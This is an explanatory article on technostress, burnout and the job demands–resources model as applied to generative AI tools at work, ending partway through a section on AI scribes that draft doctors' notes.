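# Technostress and AI tools at work: how job demands, job resources and strain interact

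## Technostress, burnout and the job demands–resources model

Technostress is strain that arises when the demands of a technology exceed a person's ability to cope. The word dates from the early years of the desktop computer. Researchers later applied it to email and smartphones, and since 2023 to generative AI, software that writes text, code or summaries on request.

Why the same tools relieve some workers and exhaust others is an old question about technostress, and generative AI has made it more pressing. Many doctors, call-centre agents, programmers and office staff now work with broadly similar AI systems, which produce a first draft for a person to use or correct. Some describe a lighter workday, while others describe a longer one, or one of the same length with less of the work they liked.

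Occupational psychologists, who study health and motivation at work, mostly look at the surrounding job to explain how AI tools affect workers. They most often use the job demands–resources model, which weighs what a job demands of a person against what it gives that person to meet those demands. Applying the model to AI requires knowing what demands a technology can place on workers, which is the subject of technostress research, and what counts as burnout, which people often confuse with being tired or worried.

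### From a "disease" to a questionnaire

Craig Brod, a psychotherapist, popularized the term in his 1984 book *Technostress: The Human Cost of the Computer Revolution*. He had noticed a new malaise among his patients and called it "a modern disease of adaptation", which he traced to an inability to cope with computers in a healthy way. Thornburg (1984), in *Technostress*, a column for the home-computer magazine *COMPUTE!*, declined to judge whether the malady was serious but had little doubt that the book itself would cause stress among readers who knew computers. Ariadne's *Managing Technostress in UK Libraries*, a guide for librarians, calls the word "disease" spurious but keeps the rest of Brod's sentence as a working definition.

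The rest of the sentence is the part that lasted, because it places the problem between the person and the machine. A program that outruns one employee's ability to cope may give a colleague no trouble at all. Later researchers spelled this out as a process. In the version that Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich (2019), in *The Technostress Trifecta*, take from general stress theory, the process has four steps:

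1. The workplace contains some technological condition, such as a new AI feature in the email program.
2. The employee judges whether the condition asks something taxing of her. If she thinks it does, it becomes a demand, or "techno-stressor".
3. She considers what options and help she has, and then she copes: she takes a course, avoids the feature, or complains about it to a colleague.
4. Psychological, physical or behavioural outcomes follow, exhaustion among them.

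The same software can affect two people differently. One may see it as a threat while the other does not, or both may see a threat but only one has someone to ask for help.

Brod relied on clinical impressions and had no way to quantify them. Tarafdar, Tu and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*, instead analysed survey answers from computer users in 223 organisations. Users who reported more technostress also reported lower productivity and more role stress, meaning conflicting or excessive expectations of them at work. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues (2008), in *The Consequences of Technostress for End Users in Organizations*, noted that no tested instrument for the subject existed and built one using answers from 608 users. One scale covered technostress creators, the conditions that cause the stress. Another covered inhibitors, the things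 an organisation does to reduce it, such as training and technical support. Users with higher creator scores had lower job satisfaction and, through it, less commitment to their employer. Users with higher inhibitor scores had higher satisfaction and more commitment.

Nearly all later work on technostress, including work on AI, builds on these scales. Their weakness is that they rely on what employees say about their software and their feelings, and an employee who dislikes her job for other reasons may well rate the software poorly too. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich found few studies that avoided this problem. Of the 27 articles they selected from 182, most relied on surveys. Five used experiments, but these simulated standard psychology tests rather than real office tasks. Two of the experiments measured a stress-related enzyme in saliva, and in one of them the results did not match the participants'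 own answers.

Researchers also use the word "technostress" inconsistently, some for the demand and others for the strain that results. Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich point out that nobody can measure "technostress" as such, only the parts of the process. Liu, Qu and Zhang (2026), in *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace*, treat technostress from generative AI as the stressor and loneliness at work as the strain. Among 290 public school teachers in Taiwan, they found that those with more of this technostress felt lonelier at work, and that lonelier teachers reported putting in less effort. Technostress had no significant direct link with effort. "High technostress" in this study means that teachers found the technology hard to keep up with, while in studies that use the word for strain it means that people felt worn out. It is clearer to keep "technostress" for the strain and to call the demands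 technostress creators. A headline about AI "raising technostress" could refer to either, so it helps to check which one the researchers measured.

### The five technostress creators in AI-assisted work

Ragu-Nathan and colleagues' scale distinguishes five creators of technostress. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) kept all five for a survey of software professionals and reworded the questions to refer to AI. The office examples below are illustrations.

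| Creator | Meaning | Example from AI-assisted office work |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | Technology makes people work more or faster | A manager expects ten client proposals a week from an employee who wrote five before the firm bought a drafting tool |
| Techno-invasion | Technology blurs the line between work and private life | An employee tries out new AI features on Sunday evening because the working week leaves no time for it |
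| Techno-complexity | People feel that their skills fall short and spend time and effort catching up | A payroll clerk cannot work out why one instruction gives a correct summary on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday |
| Techno-insecurity | People fear losing their job or standing because of new technology | A junior analyst watches a colleague who is fluent with AI take over the monthly report |
| Techno-uncertainty | Constant changes to the technology unsettle people | The supplier replaces the underlying model, and instructions that a team refined for weeks stop working |

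Tarafdar, Stich and colleagues (2024), in *Techno-eustress creators*, describe two ways that technostress creators lead to strain. Some add to the quantity of work. Overload makes people work faster, invasion extends the day, and uncertainty brings chores such as installing updates. Others use up mental energy without adding tasks, as when someone has to keep learning new functions or worries about colleagues who understand them better. A count of working hours would probably pick up the added tasks but miss most of the worry.

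AI has broadened some technostress definitions. Techno-insecurity originally came largely from employees feeling that colleagues knew more about a new system. With AI, the feared rival can be the software itself, and researchers use a separate term, AI awareness, for an employee's belief that AI could replace them or damage their career. Techno-insecurity scores from 2008 and 2026 may therefore reflect different fears. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, observe that overload now appears both when employers expect more output and when AI produces more material for people to inspect. A survey question about whether technology makes people work faster might miss someone who works at the old pace but spends the day reading AI output.

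### Demands that stimulate, and demands specific to AI

The five technostress creators cover only harm, but people also enjoy difficult technology. Hans Selye, one of the founders of stress research, used "eustress" for stress that feels like a challenge or an opportunity and "distress" for stress that feels like a threat. In 2019, Tarafdar, Cooper and Stich criticized technostress research for looking only at distress. They also found no studies of how technology might help relieve the stress, though tools that sort email by importance already existed.

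Techno-eustress is the stimulating kind of stress from technology. To measure it, Tarafdar, Stich and colleagues used two qualitative studies with 35 people and three surveys of 980 employees in four European countries, and identified four techno-eustress creators. Techno-mastery is the feeling that a technology pushes you to become better at your work, and techno-autonomy is the feeling that it pushes you to take charge of how you do it. Techno-relatedness means that the technology spurs colleagues to exchange feedback and support. Techno-enrichment is the feeling that it prompts you to make your work more interesting. In their generative AI example, the software already writes correct standard answers, so a user feels challenged to learn the subject well enough to ask it better questions.

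They treat eustress and distress as separate states with separate causes, rather than opposite ends of one scale. An employee can score high on both. For example, she may love what an AI tool lets her attempt and still resent the evenings it takes to keep up. A survey that asks only how stressful AI is, from one to five, would put her somewhere in the middle and miss both reactions.

Other researchers have studied whether AI creates stressors beyond the original five. Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating AI-induced Technostress and Coping Strategies of Professionals*, held focus groups with 19 professionals from various fields, whose expertise and jobs they saw as threatened by AI. They identified seven AI-induced stressors and classified people's ways of coping along two dimensions. The first, familiar from general stress research, is whether people tackle the problem or manage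 the emotion it causes. The second, particular to AI, is whether they lean towards the technology or towards what is distinctively human in their work. For example, an accountant who signs up for a course on AI tools would be tackling the problem and leaning towards AI. A colleague who consoles himself that clients want a person to talk to would be managing the emotion and leaning towards the human side of the work.

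Alami and colleagues read the seven as evidence that AI brings stressors beyond the established categories, and their own focus groups with 19 people at a large Danish software company support the general idea. Staff there worried about answering for work that they had not produced and did not fully understand, which none of the five classic technostress creators quite covers. A study that small can show that a stressor exists, but not how common it is or whether a questionnaire given to thousands of people would separate it from techno-complexity or techno-insecurity. Most surveys of AI at work still use the five classic creators, so they probably undercount worries about responsibility.

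### Burnout, anxiety and mental fatigue

Burnout is the outcome that researchers most often want to explain, and the word has a stricter meaning than everyday speech gives it. The reference point is the World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), which presents the definition in the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases. That text describes a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed", with three dimensions:

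- a feeling of exhaustion or depleted energy;
- greater mental distance from one's job, or negative or cynical feelings about it;
- reduced professional efficacy, the sense that one no longer does the job well.

The definition applies only to work. The classification lists burnout among the reasons people contact health services and does not count it as a medical condition.

Several questionnaires measure burnout, and they differ in what they cover. The best known is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. It measures how often people have feelings such as being drained by their work. Its general version scores exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy separately, similar to the three dimensions in the WHO's definition. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory covers exhaustion and disengagement but not efficacy. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory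 focuses on exhaustion and whether people connect it with their life in general, their work or their clients. The newer Burnout Assessment Tool also covers trouble with concentrating and controlling one's emotions. Some studies, particularly of doctors, use a single question.

These differences affect what a finding about AI means. If a tool cuts the time someone spends on paperwork, their exhaustion may fall while their cynicism stays the same, and whether a study finds less burnout then depends on its questionnaire. Estimates of the percentage of workers with burnout are even less reliable, because the classification sets no score at which burnout begins and the result depends partly on the cut-off the researchers chose.

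Anxiety differs from burnout. It is worry and tension about something that might happen, and it need not concern work. The seven-item Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale, a common screening questionnaire, measures how often symptoms such as worry and restlessness have bothered a person over the past two weeks. An employee who fears that AI will take her job within a year may be anxious but energetic, and even unusually devoted to her work, while a colleague whose targets doubled when the AI was introduced may be exhausted and cynical without fearing for his job. Researchers who measure only one of the two states can easily conclude that AI did no harm.

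Acute mental fatigue is the short-term depletion of attention and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Several hours of close concentration bring it on, and a break or a night's sleep usually clears most of it. It matters a great deal for people who check AI output. Experiments on that kind of work measure fatigue far more often than burnout, because burnout, as the WHO defines it, results from chronic stress and cannot develop during an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

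Burnout may start with fatigue. In *Job Demands–Resources theory and self-regulation*, Bakker and de Vries (2020) argue that research had neglected time and self-regulation, the way people manage their own energy and behaviour. They propose a model of how acute strain turns into lasting, severe burnout. Personality seems to play a part. According to Bakker and Costa (2014), neurotic and perfectionist employees are more likely to cope badly with high demands. A perfectionist who rereads every AI draft four times is a plausible example, but it takes months to observe fatigue turning into burnout, and few studies of AI have followed the same people for that long.

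### The job demands–resources model

Older theories of job stress tended to attribute it to a fixed set of causes. In 1979, for instance, Robert Karasek explained strain by workload and by the control people have over their work. A fixed set suits some occupations better than others, because different things wear out nurses and lorry drivers. In 2001, Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and two colleagues proposed a more flexible model, in which any working condition in any job can be classed as either a demand or a resource.

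A job demand is any aspect of a job that takes sustained effort and so is physically or mentally draining, such as time pressure, heavy lifting or angry customers. A job resource is any aspect of a job that helps people reach their goals, reduces demands or supports growth, such as autonomy, training, feedback or a helpful manager. Specific demands and resources vary between jobs, but each category should have the same effects in all of them.

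Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues (2001), in *The Job Demands–Resources Model of Burnout*, tested this with workers in human services, industry and transport. Job demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of job resources mainly to disengagement, a distant and negative attitude to the work. The pattern was very similar in all three groups. As well as surveying the workers, the researchers had observers rate the working conditions. This guards against the main weakness of the technostress surveys, which is that exhausted people may describe their jobs as harder than an observer would. Studies of AI at work rarely use observer ratings.

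One of the model's two paths leads from demands to exhaustion. People respond to demands by trying harder to protect their performance. They concentrate for longer, skip a break or finish work at home. The extra effort uses energy, and if the evening or weekend does not restore it, the shortfall accumulates. Output can hold up for quite some time while exhaustion grows, so a manager who watches only output will notice the exhaustion late.

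Job resources affect people through motivation. Someone with good tools, useful feedback and some control over their work reaches more of their goals, learns more and has reason to care. Without these resources, people stop making progress and protect themselves by withdrawing, which is the disengagement Demerouti and colleagues observed. In 2004, Wilmar Schaufeli and Bakker extended this part of the model to include a positive state they called work engagement, which consists of energy, dedication and absorption in one's work. Later versions also include personal resources, which are traits or beliefs that help a person cope, such as confidence in one's ability to use AI.

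By 2017, when Bakker and Demerouti reviewed their model in *Job demands-resources theory*, researchers had applied it in thousands of organisations. They had also found evidence that resources can weaken the effect of demands on burnout. This effect is called buffering, and detecting it requires a particular kind of statistical test.

Technostress research fits the job demands–resources model fairly easily. Technostress creators are job demands, and the inhibitors that Ragu-Nathan and colleagues measured in 2008, including training and technical support, are job resources. The model adds a reason to measure both, and to look at engagement as well as exhaustion. When AI takes over a tedious task, it removes a demand, but if the employee was proud of that task, it also removes a resource, and she may end up less tired but less interested in her work.

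The original model, however, did not account for demands that people welcome. In a 2000 study of American managers, Marcie Cavanaugh and colleagues separated challenge demands, which people see as a chance to achieve or grow, from hindrance demands, which they see as an obstacle. Responsibility and a tight but meaningful deadline are usually challenges, while red tape and unclear instructions are usually hindrances. When Eean Crawford, Jeffery LePine and Bruce Rich pooled the research in 2010, they found that each kind of demand was associated with more burnout, but that people with more challenge demands were more engaged and people with more hindrance demands were less engaged.

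A demanding technology can excite people and tire them at the same time, so enthusiasm for an AI tool is poor evidence that it doesn't strain its users. *AI is helpful*, an Aarhus University article on research into employees and "responsible AI", similarly says that such AI can improve productivity and innovation but can also lead to stress and exhaustion when it is poorly managed. Whether a demand counts as a challenge depends on the employee's judgement as well as on the task. For example, learning to write good instructions for an AI system can be interesting for someone with a free afternoon but an obstacle for someone with a report due at five.

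### One AI drafting assistant, as a demand and as a resource

In a hypothetical insurance office, each employee answers 20 customer letters a day and has an AI assistant that can turn a few lines of instruction into a letter that looks finished. Without the assistant, each letter takes 15 minutes to write, or five hours a day in total. The example illustrates how much depends on things other than the software.

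Suppose an employee using the assistant spends two minutes on the instruction for each letter and five on checking the draft. Twenty letters now take two hours and 20 minutes. That saves her two hours and 40 minutes, which she can spend on difficult cases or on finishing at a normal hour. The assistant is a job resource for her because it reduces a demand and helps her reach her goals. If she writes in a second language, it may also spare her some embarrassment.

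If her manager then raises the target to 40 letters, they take four hours and 40 minutes. That is a little less than she spent before the assistant arrived, so a time sheet would show a small improvement. But she is now responsible for twice as many letters, and her task has changed from composing to looking for mistakes in prose she didn't write. The software is the same and still saves time on each letter, but it has also become the reason for techno-overload.

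A colleague in the same office handles disputed claims. The assistant's drafts for him cite policy clauses that he has to look up, so checking each draft takes 14 minutes. Writing the instruction takes another two, so he spends 16 minutes on a letter that used to take 15. If he can choose when to use the assistant, he will write these letters without it and lose nothing. If his employer counts how often he uses it, he gains a hindrance demand and loses some autonomy, which was one of his job resources.

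AI oversight, the work of prompting, checking, correcting and monitoring AI, appears in all three situations. It is least burdensome when the employee keeps some of the time she saves, and most burdensome when she has no say over the target or the use of the tool. Experience also matters, since an employee who knows the policy clauses by heart spots a wrong one in seconds, while a new recruit may miss it. The recruit may feel more relief at first, because the assistant writes letters he could not yet write himself, but he may also have a more stressful week when a customer finds the error.

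## How demands and resources combine, and how studies test it

In the insurance office, the same AI assistant gave an employee hours to spare until her manager doubled the number of letters she had to answer for. Demands and resources often change together like this when a tool arrives. Psychologists disagree about whether a resource does extra good when the work is heavy, and a small equation shows why that matters:

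strain = 2.0 + 0.5D − 0.4R − 0.1DR

D stands for job demands, R for job resources, and DR for their product. D and R are measured in standard deviations from the average. If workloads follow a bell curve, a worker with D = 1 has a heavier load than about five in six of her peers. Strain could be a score on an exhaustion questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6, where 2.0 is the score of someone with average demands and resources. All the coefficients are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

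| Situation | D | R | Strain | Strain without the DR term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overloaded worker before the AI tool arrives | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The tool removes the extra demand | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The tool adds a resource, but higher targets double the extra demand | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| The tool comes with higher targets and less autonomy | 2 | −1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

When the tool adds a resource and targets rise, the sum is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.4. The worker now does far more but is about as strained as before, so a manager who looked only at strain would miss the extra work. When targets rise and she loses autonomy instead, R is negative, so both resource terms add to strain and the sum is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.6.

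Without the DR term, the effects are additive. Each step up in resources lowers strain by 0.4 whether demands are low or high, and each step up in demands raises it by 0.5 regardless of resources. With the DR term, a step up in demands raises strain by 0.4 for someone with R = 1 and by 0.6 for someone with R = −1. The resource then buffers the demand, meaning it weakens the demand's effect on strain as well as lowering strain directly.

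A difference of 0.2 is enough to decide whether the tool that came with higher targets leaves the worker better or worse off. Her strain was 2.5 before the tool arrived, and it ends up at 2.4 with buffering or 2.6 without it. Suppose her employer wants to keep the higher targets and still bring her strain down to 2.0. With buffering, that takes resources about 1.7 standard deviations above average. Without it, she needs resources 2.5 standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one job in a hundred would reach on a bell curve. *How Changes in Psychosocial Job Characteristics Impact Burnout in Nurses* makes the same practical point that, if the effects are additive, more control and support are not enough because high demands go on harming people.

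Buffering is plausible, and in the 2023 update of *Job demands-resources theory*, Bakker, Demerouti and Ana Sanz-Vergel mention three ways it could happen. A resource may change how people see a demand, soften their reaction to it, or limit the damage the reaction does to their health. An employee who knows a colleague will look over a doubtful AI draft may find the draft less alarming, and she may also stop thinking about it when she gets home.

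### What pooled studies found about buffering

*A Critical Review of the Job Demands-Resources Model* (Schaufeli and Taris, 2014) describes early studies in which about 60% of the tested combinations of one demand and one resource showed significant buffering, and none showed the opposite. A significant effect is one that chance would seldom produce, but it may still be tiny. Hu and colleagues (2011) found that job resources buffered the effect of demands on burnout in only one of two samples, and that the combination of demands and resources explained little beyond their separate effects.

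Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu ran a much larger test in *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands* (2021), pooling 77 samples with more than 141,505 people. They used raw data or correlation tables supplied by the original researchers. Demands, control over one's work and social support each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain, but the combinations of demands with control or support almost never had a meaningful one. People with more control or support seemed slightly less affected by demands, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both the separate and the combined effects were stronger for hindrance demands than for challenge demands.

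A non-significant result can mean either that buffering is absent or that the data are too limited to detect it. Huth and Chung-Yan (2023), in *Quantifying the Evidence for the Absence of the Job Demands*, used Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence for an effect of zero as well as against it. Stehlík (2023), a people-analytics blogger, summarises their result as strong evidence that job control does not buffer the effect of demands on well-being. He adds that Huth and Chung-Yan still regard demands and control as important because each has a direct effect.

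Measurement error in questionnaires may hide some buffering. Suppose 80% of the variation in each of the demand and resource scores reflects real differences between people. If the two scores are unrelated, only about 64% of the variation in their product is real (0.8 × 0.8). This error shrinks the estimate of buffering, and a larger sample does not correct it. Buffering may also depend on the kind of help. *No Job Demand Is an Island* cites research on matching, which found buffering more likely when the demand, the resource and the strain are of the same type. For example, an AI tool that summarises long files might reduce the mental effort of a complicated case but do little about an abusive caller.

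Support can also make employees feel incompetent and less free to choose if they do not want or need it, according to a 2003 study by Deelstra and colleagues cited in the editorial *Challenging the universality of job resources*. More rarely, researchers have found "reverse" buffering, in which a resource worsens the effect of a demand. An AI assistant that interrupts an experienced writer with suggestions could plausibly do the same.

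None of this research studied generative AI, but it gives little reason to expect that training or a helpful manager will cancel out the strain from higher targets. Those resources probably lower strain by themselves, so they are worth having at any workload. Employers are safer relying on the additive column of the table.

### Strain also changes the job

The equation treats strain as a result of working conditions, but strain may also affect those conditions. To check, researchers survey the same people at least twice and test whether initial demands predict a later rise in burnout, and whether initial burnout predicts a later rise in demands.

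Lesener, Gusy and Wolter (2019), in *The job demands-resources model*, combined 74 longitudinal studies. They rated 29 as high-quality and found serious methodological flaws in 18. The pooled results supported the job demands–resources model, but in the versions that fitted best, working conditions and well-being influenced each other.

Burnout may affect job stressors more than stressors affect burnout. In *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*, Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle analysed 48 longitudinal studies with 26,319 people. The effect of job stressors on burnout was small, while the effect of burnout on stressors was larger and varied with job control and support. Exhaustion, but not cynicism, was directly tied to stressors in both directions. However, Schaufeli and Taris describe a three-year study of Finnish dentists in which demands predicted later burnout but burnout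 did not predict later demands.

Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel explain the reverse effect by arguing that strained people concentrate less well, make more mistakes and communicate poorly, which creates new demands. An exhausted claims handler might send out a faulty AI draft on Monday and spend Tuesday on the complaint. She might also rate the same workload as heavier than when she was rested. Guthier and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, because few of the studies they analysed measured stressors objectively. Few used intervals shorter than a year, so they provide little evidence about the first weeks after a new tool arrives.

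If burnout raises demands, exhausted people may turn to AI because they are already struggling. A company that finds them among the heaviest users of its AI tools therefore cannot conclude that the tools exhausted them.

### Is "resource" just a word for whatever helped?

The main objection to the model is that people can decide what counts as a demand or a resource after seeing the results. Suppose a company introduces an AI tool, finds that exhaustion has fallen and concludes that the tool was a job resource. That label doesn't explain the fall in exhaustion, because the fall was the only reason for choosing it. If exhaustion had risen, the company could have called the same tool a demand, so neither result would have counted against the model.

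Schaufeli and Taris argue that demands use up energy by definition and resources motivate by definition, so the model describes which things occur together but not why. The two categories also overlap, because someone who lacks a resource has to work harder to reach her goals, and demands are defined by the effort they require. In the worked example, the lost autonomy is counted as a drop in resources (R = −1), but it could equally have been counted as a demand (D).

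One proposal defines demands as the aspects of a job that people value negatively and resources as those they value positively. A welcome challenge would then count as a resource, and job control that frightens someone would count as a demand. This definition seems likely to make studies of AI more circular, since an exhausted employee may well judge most of her job negatively, including the AI tool, and her strain would then help determine what counts as a demand.

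The preprint *Ceci N'est Pas Une Théorie!* is harsher. It attributes the model's popularity to its superficiality and denies that the model can explain when or why a particular demand or resource will damage health or motivate people. In a set of frequently asked questions, also called *Job demands-resources theory* (2024), Bakker and Demerouti address some of these issues, including whether a resource can be a demand and whether evidence could ever refute the theory.

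Researchers do best to classify an AI tool by what it does before they measure strain. They might count an AI assistant as a resource if it saves at least five minutes a letter and employees can decide when to use it. They can then test whether such a tool goes with lower strain, and may find that it does not. *Generative AI as a conditional job resource under job demands* (Çögenli, 2026) classified AI by function. The study divided a log of one set of AI conversations from everyday academic work into 15 episodes and coded what the AI did in each, such as simplifying complex information or structuring a plan. In episodes that needed a lot of checking or source-tracing, AI could shift demands instead of reducing them. The log cannot show whether anyone felt less strained, but the study shows that researchers can classify AI by function without knowing its effect on strain.

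Biba and Laumer (2025), in *Generative AI as Job Demand and Resource*, tested such labels with a survey. They treated AI's help with data and problem-solving as a resource, and the need to learn new skills as a demand. As they had predicted, the resource was associated with more engagement and less burnout. They had also predicted that the demand would be associated with more burnout, but it was associated with more engagement instead. Calling learning a challenge demand after the fact would explain only part of this result, because in Crawford, LePine and Rich's pooled research challenge demands were associated with more burnout as well as more engagement.

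### Other theories of stress

Karasek's demand–control model has one main resource, control, which includes how people use their skills as well as how and when they work. Later researchers added social support. In this tradition, "job strain" means the combination of high demands and low control, not its effect on the person. Researchers have not measured this combination consistently. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation* cites a review of 496 observational studies that defined it in widely different ways.

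Karasek's model treats the combination in the last row of the table, higher targets and less autonomy, as the most harmful. The model is harder to criticize as circular because it specifies in advance which resource matters. But it doesn't cover whether a tool's drafts are accurate or whether staff received training.

Stevan Hobfoll's conservation of resources theory holds that people try to keep what they value, such as skills, money or standing, and that the threat of losing these things is stressful. People who have more of them can better withstand a loss. Gains also tend to lead to further gains, and losses to further losses. On this view, a translator could feel strain on the day her agency announces an AI system, before her workload or autonomy has changed. The equation would not capture this strain unless the researcher had counted insecurity as a demand.

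Stress appraisal theory, associated with Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, explains stress mainly by how each person judges their situation, as the four-step account of technostress does. In the equation, each person would then have their own coefficients. The theory is less useful to a manager who has to redesign a job for 50 people.

Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel present job demands–resources theory as a synthesis that includes Karasek's and Hobfoll's ideas. Schaufeli and Taris argue that the model needs other theories to explain why a particular resource should help with a particular demand. Both positions can be right, because the model is a convenient way to list what an AI tool changes, but predicting which change will matter most requires a more specific theory.

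### What each kind of study can show

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI assistant exhausts people. The cheapest option is a one-off survey, which can reach thousands of employees in many occupations and show whether those who use the assistant more are also more exhausted. But it cannot show why. The link could arise because the assistant tires people, because tired people turn to it, or because managers introduced it first in the busiest departments.

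Another problem arises when people rate both their demands and their strain in the same questionnaire. Someone in a bad mood may rate everything as worse, and someone else may tick high numbers out of habit. Either tendency pushes the two scores in the same direction, which researchers call common-method bias. In an invented example, the true correlation between demands and exhaustion is 0.3, and a passing mood accounts for 20% of the variation in each set of answers. The survey would then show a correlation of 0.44 (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2). If the true correlation were zero, it would still show 0.2.

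This may partly explain why *Ten years on*, a 2010 review by Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues of 83 studies of Karasek's model and its extension, found additive effects on general well-being almost whenever the sample was large enough. For well-being at work, support was consistent in one-off surveys but weaker in longitudinal data. The bias does not always inflate results, though. Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Swider and Ryan Zimmerman in which burnout was more strongly linked to job performance when someone other than the employee rated the performance.

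A repeated survey follows the same people and can compare each person's answers over time, which removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. In a diary study that Schaufeli and Taris describe, Jana Kühnel and colleagues questioned employees over one working week. Time pressure went with more engagement on days when people had high control, and with less on days when they had little. A one-off survey could not have revealed that pattern within individuals. But other changes at the same time, such as a reorganisation in the month the AI arrives, can still distort the results, and the most exhausted people may stop answering. In some surveys with several waves, researchers measure each thing only once, such as AI use in January and burnout in March. This makes it less likely that a person's mood on one day colours both answers, but it doesn't show whether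 anyone's burnout changed.

A randomised trial assigns the assistant to staff at random. The groups should then be similar on average in everything else, including temperament and workload, so a later difference in exhaustion is evidence that the assistant caused it. But the trial measures the combined effect of the assistant and any training and targets that came with it. To find out whether a resource buffers a demand, a company would need to randomise both, for example by giving the assistant to half the staff and separately raising targets for half of each group, which few employers would agree to. Participants also usually know whether they have the tool, so their hopes and disappointments can affect their answers.

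In an ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or months in a workplace, watching people work and talking to them. She might see that the time saved on writing letters goes to answering colleagues' questions, or that staff quietly redo AI drafts to avoid looking slow. These observations help explain how a tool becomes a demand, and they can reveal things that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. An ethnography doesn't estimate an effect or show how common these patterns are in other companies, and people may behave differently when observed.

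### What the first 43 studies of AI show

*Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) is a systematic review of 43 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 1,248 records in a search up to the end of March 2026. Twenty of the studies measured burnout or a recognised part of it, such as exhaustion. The other 23, which Fang and colleagues kept separate, measured related things, such as job insecurity, or examined how AI was introduced. Only three studies were randomised, all in healthcare. The studies defined both AI and burnout too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

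Results differed by AI's role. Assisting AI, such as software that drafts medical notes, was generally linked to lower burnout. Monitoring AI, which tracks workers or assigns their tasks, was linked to higher burnout or related strain. Studies that measured AI awareness, meaning the perceived threat from AI, mostly linked it to higher burnout, while broader measures of AI adoption or use sometimes showed no direct link.

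The contrast between assisting and monitoring fits the worked example, in which a tool that removes a demand lowers strain and one that takes away autonomy raises it. However, eight of the ten burnout studies that Fang and colleagues label as assisting took place in healthcare, and most of those eight were trials or before-and-after comparisons. The two studies they label as monitoring were one-off surveys of gig workers in China. Some of the difference between the roles could therefore be due to the jobs or the study designs.

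The pattern also depends on how studies are sorted. A survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists by Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of burnout were 20% higher among those who used AI. Radiology software assists doctors, but Fang and colleagues class this study under use and perception, not assistance. Perceived threat is an employee's belief about AI, so the same program can assist an employee who also sees it as a threat.

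Even the three randomised studies tested different things. One, of 66 health practitioners, examined whether an AI note-writer reduces exhaustion. Another compared two note-writers and randomised only which one each doctor used first, so the fall in burnout from the starting level is a before-and-after result. In the third, AI tailored a programme meant to relieve nurses' burnout rather than doing part of their job.

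Some one-off surveys report suspiciously high correlations. Ali, Hussain and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 employees in Pakistan and found that exposure to AI and automation correlated at 0.72 with stress. Taken literally, exposure would account for about half of the variation in stress among these employees. Thorpe, Bean and Krieg (2026) surveyed 197 Australian workers and found no significant direct link between generative AI use and burnout. Common-method bias could explain some of the difference between these results, and so could the fact that "exposure" is a vaguer concept than use.

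A few of the studies are directly relevant to the equation. Chuang, Chiang and Lin (2025) surveyed 600 AI-using employees in three waves. Exhaustion was higher among those with more AI technostress (here meaning the demand; coefficient 0.33) and lower among those with more confidence in using AI (−0.16). Two other studies reported a form of buffering. Kim and Lee (2024), who studied 416 South Korean professionals, found that confidence in using AI weakened the path from AI adoption through job stress to burnout. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that transparency about how algorithms work weakened the harm from algorithmic control among 475 gig workers. Each result comes from a single observational study, and older research on buffering suggests that both effects may shrink in larger samples.

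Fang and colleagues also propose that strain rises when AI arrives, peaks while people adjust and falls as they master it. They present this as a hypothesis, because no study in the review followed the same employees from before AI was introduced to long-term use.

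## Doctors who use AI to write their notes

Most of the randomised evidence on AI and burnout concerns doctors using software that drafts their visit notes. Doctors are a good first case because writing notes takes them hours, hospital software logs the time, and few people become doctors to do this work. If removing a demand relieves strain, as the job demands–resources model predicts, doctors who use this software should have less strain.

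### Record-keeping and the AI scribe

After each visit, a doctor has to enter the patient's complaint, the findings, the diagnosis and the plan in the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study that timed doctors at work. The doctors spent 49.2% of the office day on records and other desk work, 27% face to face with patients, and another one to two hours on records each evening. For primary care, NEJM Clinician reports about an hour in the record for every hour of clinical care. American hospitals call the evening work "pajama time". It is a job demand that also takes up time doctors would otherwise use to recover.

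An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. It is "ambient" because it runs in the background while doctor and patient talk. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, describe how doctors and other clinicians at six American health systems used one called Abridge:

1. The clinician picks the patient from the day's schedule, asks for consent and records the conversation.
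2. When the visit ends, the software produces a draft in the standard format of a medical note.
3. The clinician reads the draft and corrects it. Highlighting a passage brings up the transcript or the audio behind it.
4. The corrected text goes into the patient's record, and after a short grace period the system erases the recording.

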